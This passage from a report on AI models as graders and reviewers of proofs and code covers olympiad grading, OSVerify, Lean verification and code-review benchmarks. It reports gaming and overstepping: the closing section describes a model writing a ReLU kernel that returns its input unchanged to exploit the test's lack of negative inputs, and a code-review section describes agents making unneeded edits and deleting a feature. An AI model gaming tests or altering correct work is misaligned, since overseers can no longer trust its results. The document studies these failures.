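The sixth problem, for example, is about sharing cupcakes among people who value them differently. The reference solution connects people to groups of cupcakes and then applies Hall's theorem, a result about when each member of one set can be paired with a different member of another. One faulty proof connected people to individual cupcakes, which made the later steps useless, and the experts gave it 0. With the marking scheme, GPT-5 mini identified the mistake but still awarded points for using Hall's theorem. Its grades averaged 5.62 with the scheme and 0.75 without it. In another grading of this problem, where the experts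 also gave 0, Kimi K2.5 gave full marks in all 16 attempts with the scheme and averaged 0.69 without it.

Ospanov and colleagues conclude that larger models avoid this mistake, but one of their examples suggests otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro recognized a wrong definition in a proof for the cupcake problem but still gave full credit for the steps that depended on it. It most often gave the proof a 6, while the experts again gave a 0.

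Planted errors may make this problem worse. A proof edited from the reference keeps its outline and key terms, so it matches the scheme well even when an early step is wrong. Ospanov and colleagues also tested two small models on ProofBench, a collection of proofs that models wrote and experts graded. The reference and scheme raised kappa from 0.47 to 0.70 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.49 to 0.80 for Qwen3.5-27B. With the same aids, both models scored about 0.3 on the 48 edited proofs. Kappa depends partly on how widely the grades vary, so the two collections are not strictly comparable, but the result suggests that reference material can help small models review proofs with natural errors.

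### Making the reviewer argue for every grade

Having a model grade each proof several times and taking the most common grade did little to correct overly generous grading. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same grade in all 16 attempts on 38 of the 48 proofs, so its mistakes were mostly consistent and voting could not remove them.

Ospanov and colleagues therefore designed a method called MABGrader, which makes the model write the best case it can for each grade from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how well these cases hold up against the proof. It rates each case once and uses the remaining ratings where they seem most useful. In round t, it chooses the grade g with the highest value of

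average rating of g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

N_g is the number of ratings grade g has already received. The second term is large for grades with few ratings, which keeps the method from settling too quickly on a grade that leads early. The constant c controls the strength of this effect.

A vote among 16 ordinary attempts gave Gemini 3 Pro a kappa of 0.45 and Qwen3.5-27B a kappa of 0.30. With 16 ratings per proof, the method raised these to 0.63 and 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already strong, rose only from 0.64 to 0.66. Most of the benefit seems to come from arguing for every grade, since Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.56 without the formula when it rated the case for each grade five times. That took 40 ratings, while the formula achieved about the same kappa with 16.

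The method also favors strictness, because it chooses the lower grade when the cases for two grades are rated equally. In one example, the cases for 5 and 7 points both received top ratings, and this rule alone produced the experts' grade of 5. The rule helps when a reviewer is too generous, but it could make a reviewer that is already too strict less accurate.

### Trained answer checkers

Some developers train models specifically to check answers against a reference. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared such checkers with general-purpose models on 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four sciences. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote the answers, and people labeled them as correct or incorrect. Every reviewer had the correct answer, so its main task was to decide whether QwQ-32B's answer matched it.

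Checking an answer against a reference can be hard because correct answers can be written in different forms. In a physics question about the path of a particle, the reference answer was y = (2/3)x − 20/3, while the model answered x = (3/2)y + 10, which describes the same line. In chemistry, a checker has to treat "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" as the same answer.

The table compares xVerify-8B, a trained checker, with two general-purpose models. Each cell gives the reviewer's accuracy, followed by the share of correct answers it accepted.

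| Subject | xVerify-8B (trained checker) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B, with room to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.6% / 55.8% | 78.2% / 92.0% | 85.4% / 80.1% |
| Physics | 92.7% / 92.7% | 86.7% / 98.2% | 97.0% / 98.5% |
| Chemistry | 96.4% / 96.5% | 89.5% / 82.2% | 92.6% / 95.9% |
| Biology | 88.0% / 91.1% | 68.7% / 83.0% | 84.3% / 92.9% |
| Overall | 90.0% / 85.5% | 83.5% / 93.7% | 91.1% / 93.7% |

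xVerify-8B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B in every subject, but it rejected 44% of the correct mathematics answers, compared with 8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Since Qwen2.5-7B accepted so many more correct answers and was still less accurate, it must also have accepted many more wrong ones. In chemistry and biology, the trained checker was better on both measures.

The first two models had to give their verdicts in a few words. Qwen3-14B could write out its reasoning first and was slightly more accurate overall than the best trained checker under the same conditions (91.1% versus 90.9%). But the larger Qwen3-32B reached only 84.7%, so neither a model's size nor the chance to write out its reasoning guarantees that it will be a good checker.

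Li and colleagues recommend using a general-purpose model as a first filter and a trained checker as a second. This should let fewer wrong answers through, but it cannot recover correct answers that the trained checker rejects. In mathematics, it might work better to send the answers it rejects to a person or a stronger model.

### Wrong, narrow and missing references

A wrong reference can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited expert references so that they led to the wrong answer, and average kappa was 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. An unrelated reference did not do similar harm. With the wrong references, the reviewers' mistakes were mostly rejections of correct answers. When they accepted a correct answer, they had occasionally noticed that the reference was wrong and ignored it, but more often they had failed to see that the answer differed from the reference.

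Wrong references are also a practical problem. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers for their 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. Using them unchecked would have penalized some models for correct answers.

Even a correct reference may be too narrow. The marking scheme for the digits problem gives 3 of its 7 points for one particular algebraic step, which a valid proof by another route might not use. Two of the grading prompts that Ospanov and colleagues tested include a warning that the reference is only one valid approach. But their experiment cannot show how well this warning works, because all 48 proofs came from the reference solutions. A stronger test would include correct proofs that take a different route and measure how often reviewers mark them down.

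The most serious limit of reviewing with a reference answer is that someone must already have a correct one. This is realistic for exams and for testing models, where a reviewer can check thousands of answers against one reference. It is much less so when a specialist model produces something new, such as a proof no one has found before or advice for a patient whose case no expert has yet worked through.

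Experts can grade a sample of answers to correct for a reviewer's average errors, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) shows that if the reviewer is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. A team that needed 1,000 labels to measure a model's accuracy would still need at least 500, no matter how many answers the reviewer graded.

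## Weaker reviewers on research-level proofs

A new proof of an open problem has no reference answer to compare it with. OpenAI created hundreds of such cases on October 6, 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. Less than a day later, it withdrew three because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

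OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and clarify assumptions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up.

We do not know who or what found the sign error, so the withdrawals are not evidence for or against reviewer models. We know slightly more about the checking before release. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half of the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI posted them, and that its internal review had missed mistakes in some of them. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI, who called it "the beginning, not the completion."

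Few people can referee a research-level proof, and no group of them could read 722 such proofs quickly. A reviewer model could help by discarding wrong proofs before an expert sees them, even if it could not have written the proofs itself.

### Separating the search for errors from their confirmation

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed OSVerify, a method for this situation. They assume that correct proofs are rare and valuable, so a reviewer must almost never reject one. Within that limit, it should reject as many wrong proofs as possible to save the experts' time, which in this report's terms means maximizing the detection rate at a fixed, low false alarm rate.

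The method assumes that confirming an error is easier than finding it. Suppose a long proof divides both sides of an equation by a − b. A reader may pass over this line. If someone asks whether a could equal b there, the same reader only has to look for an assumption that rules it out.

OSVerify therefore uses separate model calls for the two jobs:

1. A model splits the proof into two parts at a natural boundary and then splits each part again, unless it is already too small to divide. Counting the whole proof and the intermediate parts, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
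2. For each piece, the model lists possible errors. It can see the whole proof but concentrates on that piece. It has to explain where each error is and why it might invalidate the proof.
3. The model then receives the problem, the whole proof and just one of the proposed errors. It decides whether the error is not real, minor or substantial, and it repeats this judgment 16 times.
4. The proof's score is the largest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one proposed error received. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, OSVerify rejects the proof.

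Step 4 uses the largest share because one substantial error invalidates a proof, no matter how many of the other objections are mistaken.

Separating the search for errors from the check of what it reports also lets each use a different standard. The search prompt tells the model to lean toward reporting an important step that lacks a justification, because the later check will catch false alarms. A model that gives a single verdict on a whole proof has to find errors and avoid false alarms at the same time.

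Nie and colleagues used weak reviewers, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the reviewer to solve reliably. The reviewers had no reference solutions or proof-checking software. This setup mainly tests an ability gap, but research proofs also rely on specialist literature, so a knowledge gap probably contributes.

### Judging one error is easier than judging a whole proof

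Nie and colleagues tested the underlying idea on proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians publish problems from their current research for AI systems to attempt. The project has released two batches of ten problems each. The test set has 94 solutions, 59 wrong and 35 correct. People wrote 17 of the 94, and AI systems wrote nearly all the rest.

The researchers measured how well gpt-oss-120b separated good from bad by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If s is the reviewer's score for how strongly it favors rejection, then

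AUROC = P(s(wrong) > s(correct)) + ½ P(s(wrong) = s(correct))

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong proof gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A reviewer that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every wrong proof above every correct one scores 1. The measure does not depend on the researcher's threshold for rejecting a proof.

The AUROC of gpt-oss-120b was 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged individual proposed errors. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, d′ was about 0.7 and 1.8, respectively. The ten models compared on clinical notes had d′ values between 0.11 and 0.55.

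The two AUROC figures measure somewhat different things. Experts labeled the whole proofs, but another model, GPT-6 Astra, determined which of the proposed errors were substantial, so some of the 0.90 may reflect agreement between two models. The 0.90 also covers only errors that the search proposed, because the second stage doesn't judge errors that the search missed.

### Detection at a 5% false alarm limit

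The more useful test is whether the complete method catches more wrong proofs. Nie and colleagues compared it with asking the reviewer for a single verdict on the whole proof, and with voting, where the reviewer judges the whole proof 16 times and rejects it if enough verdicts are negative.

They used two sets of competition problems as well as the First Proof set. Putnam100 has 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Hard2Verify has 200 model-written solutions that experts checked step by step. The table shows detection rates with the false alarm rate capped at 5%.

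| Reviewer and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, one verdict | 0% | 66.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, voting | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

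A result of 0% means the method rejected too many correct proofs to stay within the limit, so it had to accept every proof.

Extra votes did not close the gap. When gpt-oss-120b judged each First Proof solution 64 times instead of 16, its detection rate stayed at 35.6%. As with the olympiad grades, voting cannot correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. When each method used about 128,000 tokens (small units of text that a model reads or writes) per Putnam solution, OSVerify detected 86.2% of the wrong solutions and voting detected 41.4%.

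For the trained version, the researchers left the search unchanged and trained the model that judges proposed errors. They used 1,687 proposed errors from competition problems and rewarded the model whenever its verdict matched the label. None of the examples came from First Proof, so the rise there from 58.0% to 62.3% suggests that some of the skill carries over to research mathematics. Training did not help on Hard2Verify, because the untrained version was already confirming nearly all the real errors the search had found.

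The gains on Putnam100 are harder to interpret. All of its correct solutions are official ones, while models wrote all the wrong ones. A reviewer could partly tell them apart by style, and the training examples included other Putnam solutions. The official solutions are also public, so the reviewer may have seen them before. First Proof is the better test because it mixes human and model authors and was released after both reviewers.

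But the First Proof set has only 35 correct proofs, so a 5% limit allows the reviewer to wrongly reject only one, since two would be 5.7%. A single unusual proof can therefore change the threshold and, with it, the detection rate.

The researchers also chose each threshold on the same proofs they used for the final score, which favors every method that has a threshold to adjust. They checked this on the Putnam problems by setting the threshold on 100 separate correct solutions. OSVerify then caught 45 of the 58 wrong solutions and rejected 2 of the 50 correct ones, while voting caught no wrong solutions. They did not report a similar check for research-level proofs.

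### How many proofs an expert has to read

Nie and colleagues convert these rates into the number of proofs an expert reads for each correct proof that gets through. Let p be the share of all submitted proofs that are correct, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Then

reviews per correct proof = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − D) / (p(1 − F))

The 1 represents the correct proof, and the fraction is the number of wrong proofs the reviewer accepts for each correct one.

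Suppose one proof in ten is correct, so an expert without a reviewer reads an average of ten proofs to find a correct one. Given 100 proofs, a reviewer with a false alarm rate of 5% passes an average of 9.5 of the 10 correct proofs to the expert. With OSVerify's detection rate of 58.0%, it also passes along 37.8 of the 90 wrong ones. The expert then reads 47.3 proofs to find 9.5 correct ones, or about 5.0 proofs for each correct one.

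| Method | Detection rate on First Proof | Reviews if 1 proof in 10 is correct | Reviews if 1 proof in 100 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 10 | 100 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 7.1 | 67.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 5.0 | 44.8 |
| OSVerify with training | 62.3% | 4.6 | 40.3 |

So a weak reviewer can halve the experts' work, but it rejects one correct proof in 20. It cannot replace the experts, because in the example with 100 proofs, about 80% of the proofs that OSVerify accepts are still wrong, compared with 90% of the original 100.

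The formula also assumes that every review takes the same amount of time. Wrong proofs that pass the filter are likely to contain errors that are harder to find, so experts may need longer to review each one and save less time than expected from the counts alone.

### Mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify to review 11 of OpenAI's preprints, each on a central problem in an area of mathematics. Liu, a co-author of the OSVerify paper, says these preprints came from the October release. They include work on the four-dimensional Kakeya problem, which concerns sets that contain a line segment in every direction, and on the Langlands program, a collection of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields.

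OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of the 11. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes. The proofs or statements needed correcting, but the main conclusions remained valid after revision.

Liu identifies the reviewing model as GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available at the time, so this was not a case of a weak reviewer checking a strong generator. GPT-6 Astra may still have been weaker than the unreleased model that wrote the preprints, but the gap was much smaller than in the benchmark tests.

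Nie et al. and Liu both report that human experts confirmed the mistakes, but they do not name the experts or mention any confirmation from OpenAI. They also do not report how many objections the experts dismissed, so the false alarm rate is unknown. A reviewer that raised 50 objections per paper could also find a real mistake in all 11 papers, but people would have to do much more work to check its objections.

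Liu describes two cases that compare OSVerify more directly with ordinary AI review. One is a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Liu and two colleagues worked on the proof with AI. Twelve rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, caught a mistake that affected three parts of the draft and proposed a repair for each.

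The other case involved more serious mistakes. The mathematician Q. Tang used GPT-6 Pro to write a proof that two ways of constructing a mathematical basis give the same result. OpenAI's Codex agent reviewed the draft, and OSVerify then caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong in three more reviews. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

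These cases suggest that how a reviewer works can matter more than how strong its model is. However, the method's developers chose the examples and do not report how often ordinary review caught an error that OSVerify missed.

### Requiring a justification for every step

OSVerify rejects a proof only if it can point to a specific error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tests a stricter rule, under which the reviewer accepts a proof only if it can justify every step.

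Sun's reviewer rewrites each step in more detail and records what the step depends on. It separates statements in the proof from results from the outside literature and from routine logic. For an outside result, it must supply a proof or a precise citation. This requirement is meant to stop the reviewer from accepting an invented theorem because it sounds familiar.

A step starts as "open" and becomes "verified" once the reviewer justifies it. If the reviewer thinks a step is wrong, it must identify a specific flaw, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and then reconsider whether the flaw is real. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if it resumes work five times without making progress on the remaining steps.

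Sun tried this on 21 First Proof solutions, 10 wrong and 11 correct. A reviewer that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The two it missed made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous style. A step-by-step reviewer caught all 10 but failed to verify 3 of the 11 correct proofs.

The sample is too small for a precise comparison. A reviewer that catches only 75% of wrong proofs would still catch all ten in about one of every 18 tests of this size. Sun also picked the proofs as a difficult test, so the rates may not hold for other research papers.

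In one of the three failures, the proof used a subgroup of a real semisimple Lie group, a kind of group that describes continuous symmetries. Specialists in this area take for granted that such a group is "linear", meaning that it can be written as a group of matrices. The general definition does not guarantee this, so the reviewer did not assume it and could not complete the check.

The reviewer's logic was sound, but it raised this false alarm because it lacked knowledge of a convention that the intended readers share. More careful reasoning would not have helped, and the whole-proof reviewer avoided the false alarm only because it overlooked the issue. A list of the field's conventions might help, although Sun did not test one.

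### Rewriting a proof in self-contained blocks

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model reorganize the proof before reviewing it. The model divides the proof into blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument in ordinary language, and records which blocks rely on which others. These dependencies must not form a loop, because the argument would then be circular.

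A reviewer then checks one block at a time, assuming the blocks it relies on are correct. Another model call collects the objections and selects those serious enough to report. Each check involves only a short piece of text, which should help because models tend to get worse at a task as their input gets longer.

One example comes from a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. An early result shows that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later argument wrongly infers from this that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. The result and the argument are far apart in the original solution. In the rewritten version they appear next to each other, and the reviewer caught the error.

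To test the method on real mistakes, Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers, containing 109 known errors, whose authors later posted a correction and identified the faulty lemma or theorem. With GPT-5.4 mini as the reviewer and eight attempts per paper, both the new method and an ordinary review missed roughly 40% of the errors. The new method missed fewer and raised fewer objections that matched no known error.

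Some of those unmatched objections may have been right, since authors disclose only the errors they know about. But the test is lenient in that a reviewer gets credit for naming the right lemma even if its objection to the lemma is mistaken.

The researchers therefore built a stricter test from 16 First Proof solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct, with referee reports explaining 24 errors. To get credit, a reviewer had to describe the actual problem. GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with the new method and 54% without it, a difference of about three errors that needs confirmation on a larger set. About 77% of its objections were valid either way. With repeated attempts, the new method found 71% of the errors, while ordinary review hardly improved.

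A model rewriting a proof may fill a gap, which would hide the error from the reviewer, or garble a correct step, which would cause a false alarm. Barkallah and colleagues reduce this risk by having a model compare the rewrite with the original and fix any differences. Without this comparison, the method did worse but still outperformed ordinary review.

The block method also combines well with OSVerify. Nie and colleagues used the block method to search for errors on Hard2Verify and then judged each proposed error separately. The second step raised detection from 89.6% to 94.4% at a 5% false alarm limit, and from 0% to 92.6% with no false alarms allowed. The search alone could not avoid rejecting at least one correct solution.

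### An audit of mathematics papers

A reviewer can also ignore the proof and test whether the theorem is true. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes such an audit in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on a preprint server and search for counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and sorted by severity.

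| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

A counterexample is usually much easier to check than to find, so readers don't have to trust a reviewer that supplies one as much as a reviewer that only says whether a proof is correct.

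The approach cannot detect an invalid step in the proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists. Most of the mistakes in OpenAI's 11 preprints may have been of this kind, since the main conclusions survived. The share of papers with a faulty proof could therefore be higher than the audit's rates, which reflect only how often the model found a false statement.

Major errors were much rarer in the newer papers. The 1.5% is only two papers, but at the earlier rate we would expect about eight, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Gehrunger thinks that many authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. Less reassuringly, he also mentions that more of the recent papers may be partly AI-generated, and that a model may have a harder time finding errors in AI-generated arguments. This is plausible, since Zhou and colleagues' reviewers missed more errors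 from stronger generators.

The audit cannot separate these explanations. To do so, researchers could plant the same kinds of error in AI-written and human-written papers and compare how often the model finds them.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) gives an idea of how reliable such audits can be in a neighboring field. It describes a checker, built on GPT-5, that searched published AI papers only for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and calculations. Human experts examined 316 of the checker's findings and confirmed 263, or 83%. Authors would therefore have good reason to look at each finding, though this rate doesn't show how many mistakes the checker missed.

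### What formal proof removes and what it leaves

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a reviewer's judgment of an argument by writing the proof in a formal language. The most widely used one in this work is Lean, in which definitions, statements and proofs are all computer code. A small core program checks every step and rejects any that does not follow from the rules, no matter how strong the generator was or how convincing the proof looks.

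Formal verification has made it possible to trust proofs that no person could read. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof while working with Claude. Liu reports that it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. No natural-language reviewer, weak or strong, could offer comparable certainty about a document of that size.

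Formal proof used to be impractical for most research. Barkallah and colleagues give this as a reason for their method, noting that formalizing new mathematics could take experts months or years and that Lean's libraries lacked many of the necessary concepts. AI is quickly making formalization more practical. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. But many AI-written proofs still appear without any verification, as the October release showed.

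Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Epoch AI, a research organization that tests AI systems on open problems, is confident in Lean proofs only on the condition that the formal statement matches the intended problem. An existing Google project had already formalized 50 of the 68 problems in Epoch's collection, and Epoch had an AI system formalize the other 18. These statements passed an initial review, but Epoch warns that they may still contain errors.

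Such an error could occur in formalizing the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, like 11 and 13. Suppose someone formalizes it as the claim that, for any number n, there are primes p and q larger than n such that q − p is at most 2. This version doesn't require p and q to be different, so choosing the same prime twice satisfies it. A proof then only has to show that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid already did. Lean would accept that proof, even though the conjecture would still be open.

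A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking the statement takes much less work, but it still requires knowledge of the field. A reviewer that does not know that specialists assume certain groups are linear could approve a formal statement that omits this condition, or object to one that correctly includes it.

Experts can also disagree about whether a theorem has been formalized correctly. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that fluid flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, along with a Lean version of about 230,000 lines. Lean had checked every step, but Liu recounts that mathematicians still disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one.

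## Reviewing code by reading it and by running it

Few programs come with a formal proof, but a reviewer can run almost any of them. To check whether a function fails on an empty list, it can run the function on one. No one can check a diagnosis or an interpretation of a contract this way. A reviewer can still find many errors by reading the code, because a program can be wrong even if it passes every test.

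### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

In 2024, OpenAI trained a reviewer called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. It could read code and comment on passages but could not run the code. Most of its training examples contained planted errors (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They were also asked to check that a reviewer model missed each bug at least once in three attempts.

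In one example, a function should return several separate empty lists. A contractor changed it to return several references to one list. The output looks the same at first, but adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python reviewed code. They took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones.

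The natural bugs were easier for people, because the test included only bugs that a person had already noticed. To look for errors that people had missed, McAleese and colleagues also had a version of CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a rating that low.

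McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did poorly mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they sometimes lacked knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, even though they were experienced programmers.

CriticGPT's main weakness was that it reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and an invented one. OpenAI made this balance adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

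predicted rating + c × number of passages criticized

A larger c favors longer critiques, which identify more of the real bugs but also include more imaginary ones. People who started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit or delete them caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

### What OpenAI changed for everyday use

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code. By late 2025, OpenAI was using a newer reviewer on every internal pull request (a proposed set of code changes). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes two main additions. The reviewer can open any file in the project's repository, and it can run code.

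Most earlier systems were given little more than the diff, the list of changed lines. A changed line can look wrong when another file already handles the problem, or look right when another file depends on the old behavior. GPT-5 found many serious problems from the diff alone but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review helped further. Trębacz and colleagues tested repository access and code execution together, so we do not know how much of the improvement came from running code.

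OpenAI deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs to keep false alarms low, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a certain bug saves 60 minutes, checking the reviewer's comment takes 10, and a false alarm loses trust worth another 20. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, its expected value in minutes is 60p − 10 − 20(1 − p), or 80p − 30. The reviewer should comment if it is more than 37.5% sure. For a smaller bug that would save only 15 minutes if caught, it should be more than about 86% sure.

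Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The share was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for those written by people. These figures do not measure accuracy, because an engineer may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change. But in a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer also found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. Codex and the reviewer use the same underlying model, so this fits Lu and colleagues' finding that reviewers tend to accept errors from models similar to themselves. The bugs in Codex's code may also have been harder to find.

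Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. This mistake is more dangerous when the reviewer is tuned to report only high-confidence problems.

### How many real bugs current models find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the best measurements from outside the companies that make the models, although most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a coding assistant. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a natural bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the project accepted the change, and the other half were found only afterward.

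The reviewer could explore the repository and run code but was not told that there was a bug. The table shows how often its five most serious comments included the known bug.

| Reviewer | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people found later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

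So Claude Opus 5 would have caught nearly two thirds of the bugs that human reviewers missed. Averaged over both columns, the best Claude model's score rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in about five months, and stronger models have come out since. The results may overstate all the models' abilities, because the projects are public and the models could have seen the later fixes in training.

Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 800 pull requests from two private repositories at a large company. Performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46% of the public ones, but this difference explained only a fifth of the drop. The researchers suggest that the private code also required knowledge that was not in the models' training data. If so, the models had the same kind of knowledge gap that Lojban may have exposed in FindTheFlaws.

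The reviewers usually looked in the right place but often missed the bug. The six strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but they identified the bug in only 56.2%. In a pull request for Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the author's description both stated what a condition was meant to do. The code did something else, and every model accepted it. An outdated comment misled a reviewer in a similar way in Hu and colleagues' study.

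Running the code can expose such a mismatch, but the reviewers spent only 8% of their steps running anything and 75% reading and searching. Claude Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often and found a few bugs the other models missed. When it reviewed a change to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, it collected about 25 archived web pages and ran the new code on them. The code was supposed to extract an identifier from livestream pages, but it did so for only two of the nine that Claude tested.

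More context does not always help. In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of 350 pull requests, pasting the contents of files into the prompt made models worse at finding problems that depended on context. The study attributes this to the extra text diluting the models' attention. A reviewer with tools can choose which files to open, which may be why repository access helped OpenAI's reviewer.

### False alarms on correct code

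CRBugBench provides no false alarm rate, because every pull request contains a bug and no one checked the reviewers' other comments. Claude Opus 5 wrote roughly six comments per review, and some may have described real bugs that nobody had recorded.

*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined false alarms as well as missed defects in 2,269 reviews from projects where authors had revised their code in response to comments. The models missed many known defects and raised many false alarms, even though they could read the earlier discussion of each change, and they did worse as the number of review rounds grew. They were especially likely to miss defects that were complex or easy to overlook.

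The study may overstate the number of false alarms, because a finding counted as real only if a human reviewer had raised the same problem. Zheng and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out pull requests that later proved to contain a bug. Other false alarms came from a model reporting a defect that the code's author had already fixed.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested directly for false alarms by asking coding agents to review and fix five correct pull requests, with five runs per pull request. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 made unnecessary edits in 80% of runs and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When the agents could consult an external checker, which reported no problems, they left the code alone in all 75 runs.

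Five pull requests are too few for a reliable rate, and the instruction to "fix" implies that something is broken. Still, only the weakest of the three models ever left the code unchanged without help, so stronger models are not necessarily more restrained.

None of these benchmarks varies the strength of the model that wrote the code. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared agents of different strengths and found that judges that only read the code accepted more failed solutions as the agents became more capable.

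### A GPU kernel that passes its tests

Some code has to follow the rules of a specialized field as well as the ordinary rules that most programmers know. GPU kernels are a well-studied example. These small programs run on graphics processors and do much of the heavy arithmetic in AI systems, and writing them takes knowledge of both the hardware and the mathematics.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had seven general-purpose models write fast kernels for 250 benchmark problems. The usual test runs a kernel on random numbers between 0 and 1 and compares its output with that of a trusted, slower program. GPT-5.5 exploited the lack of negative inputs when it wrote a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its kernel returned the input unchanged and appeared to run 374 times as fast as the original.

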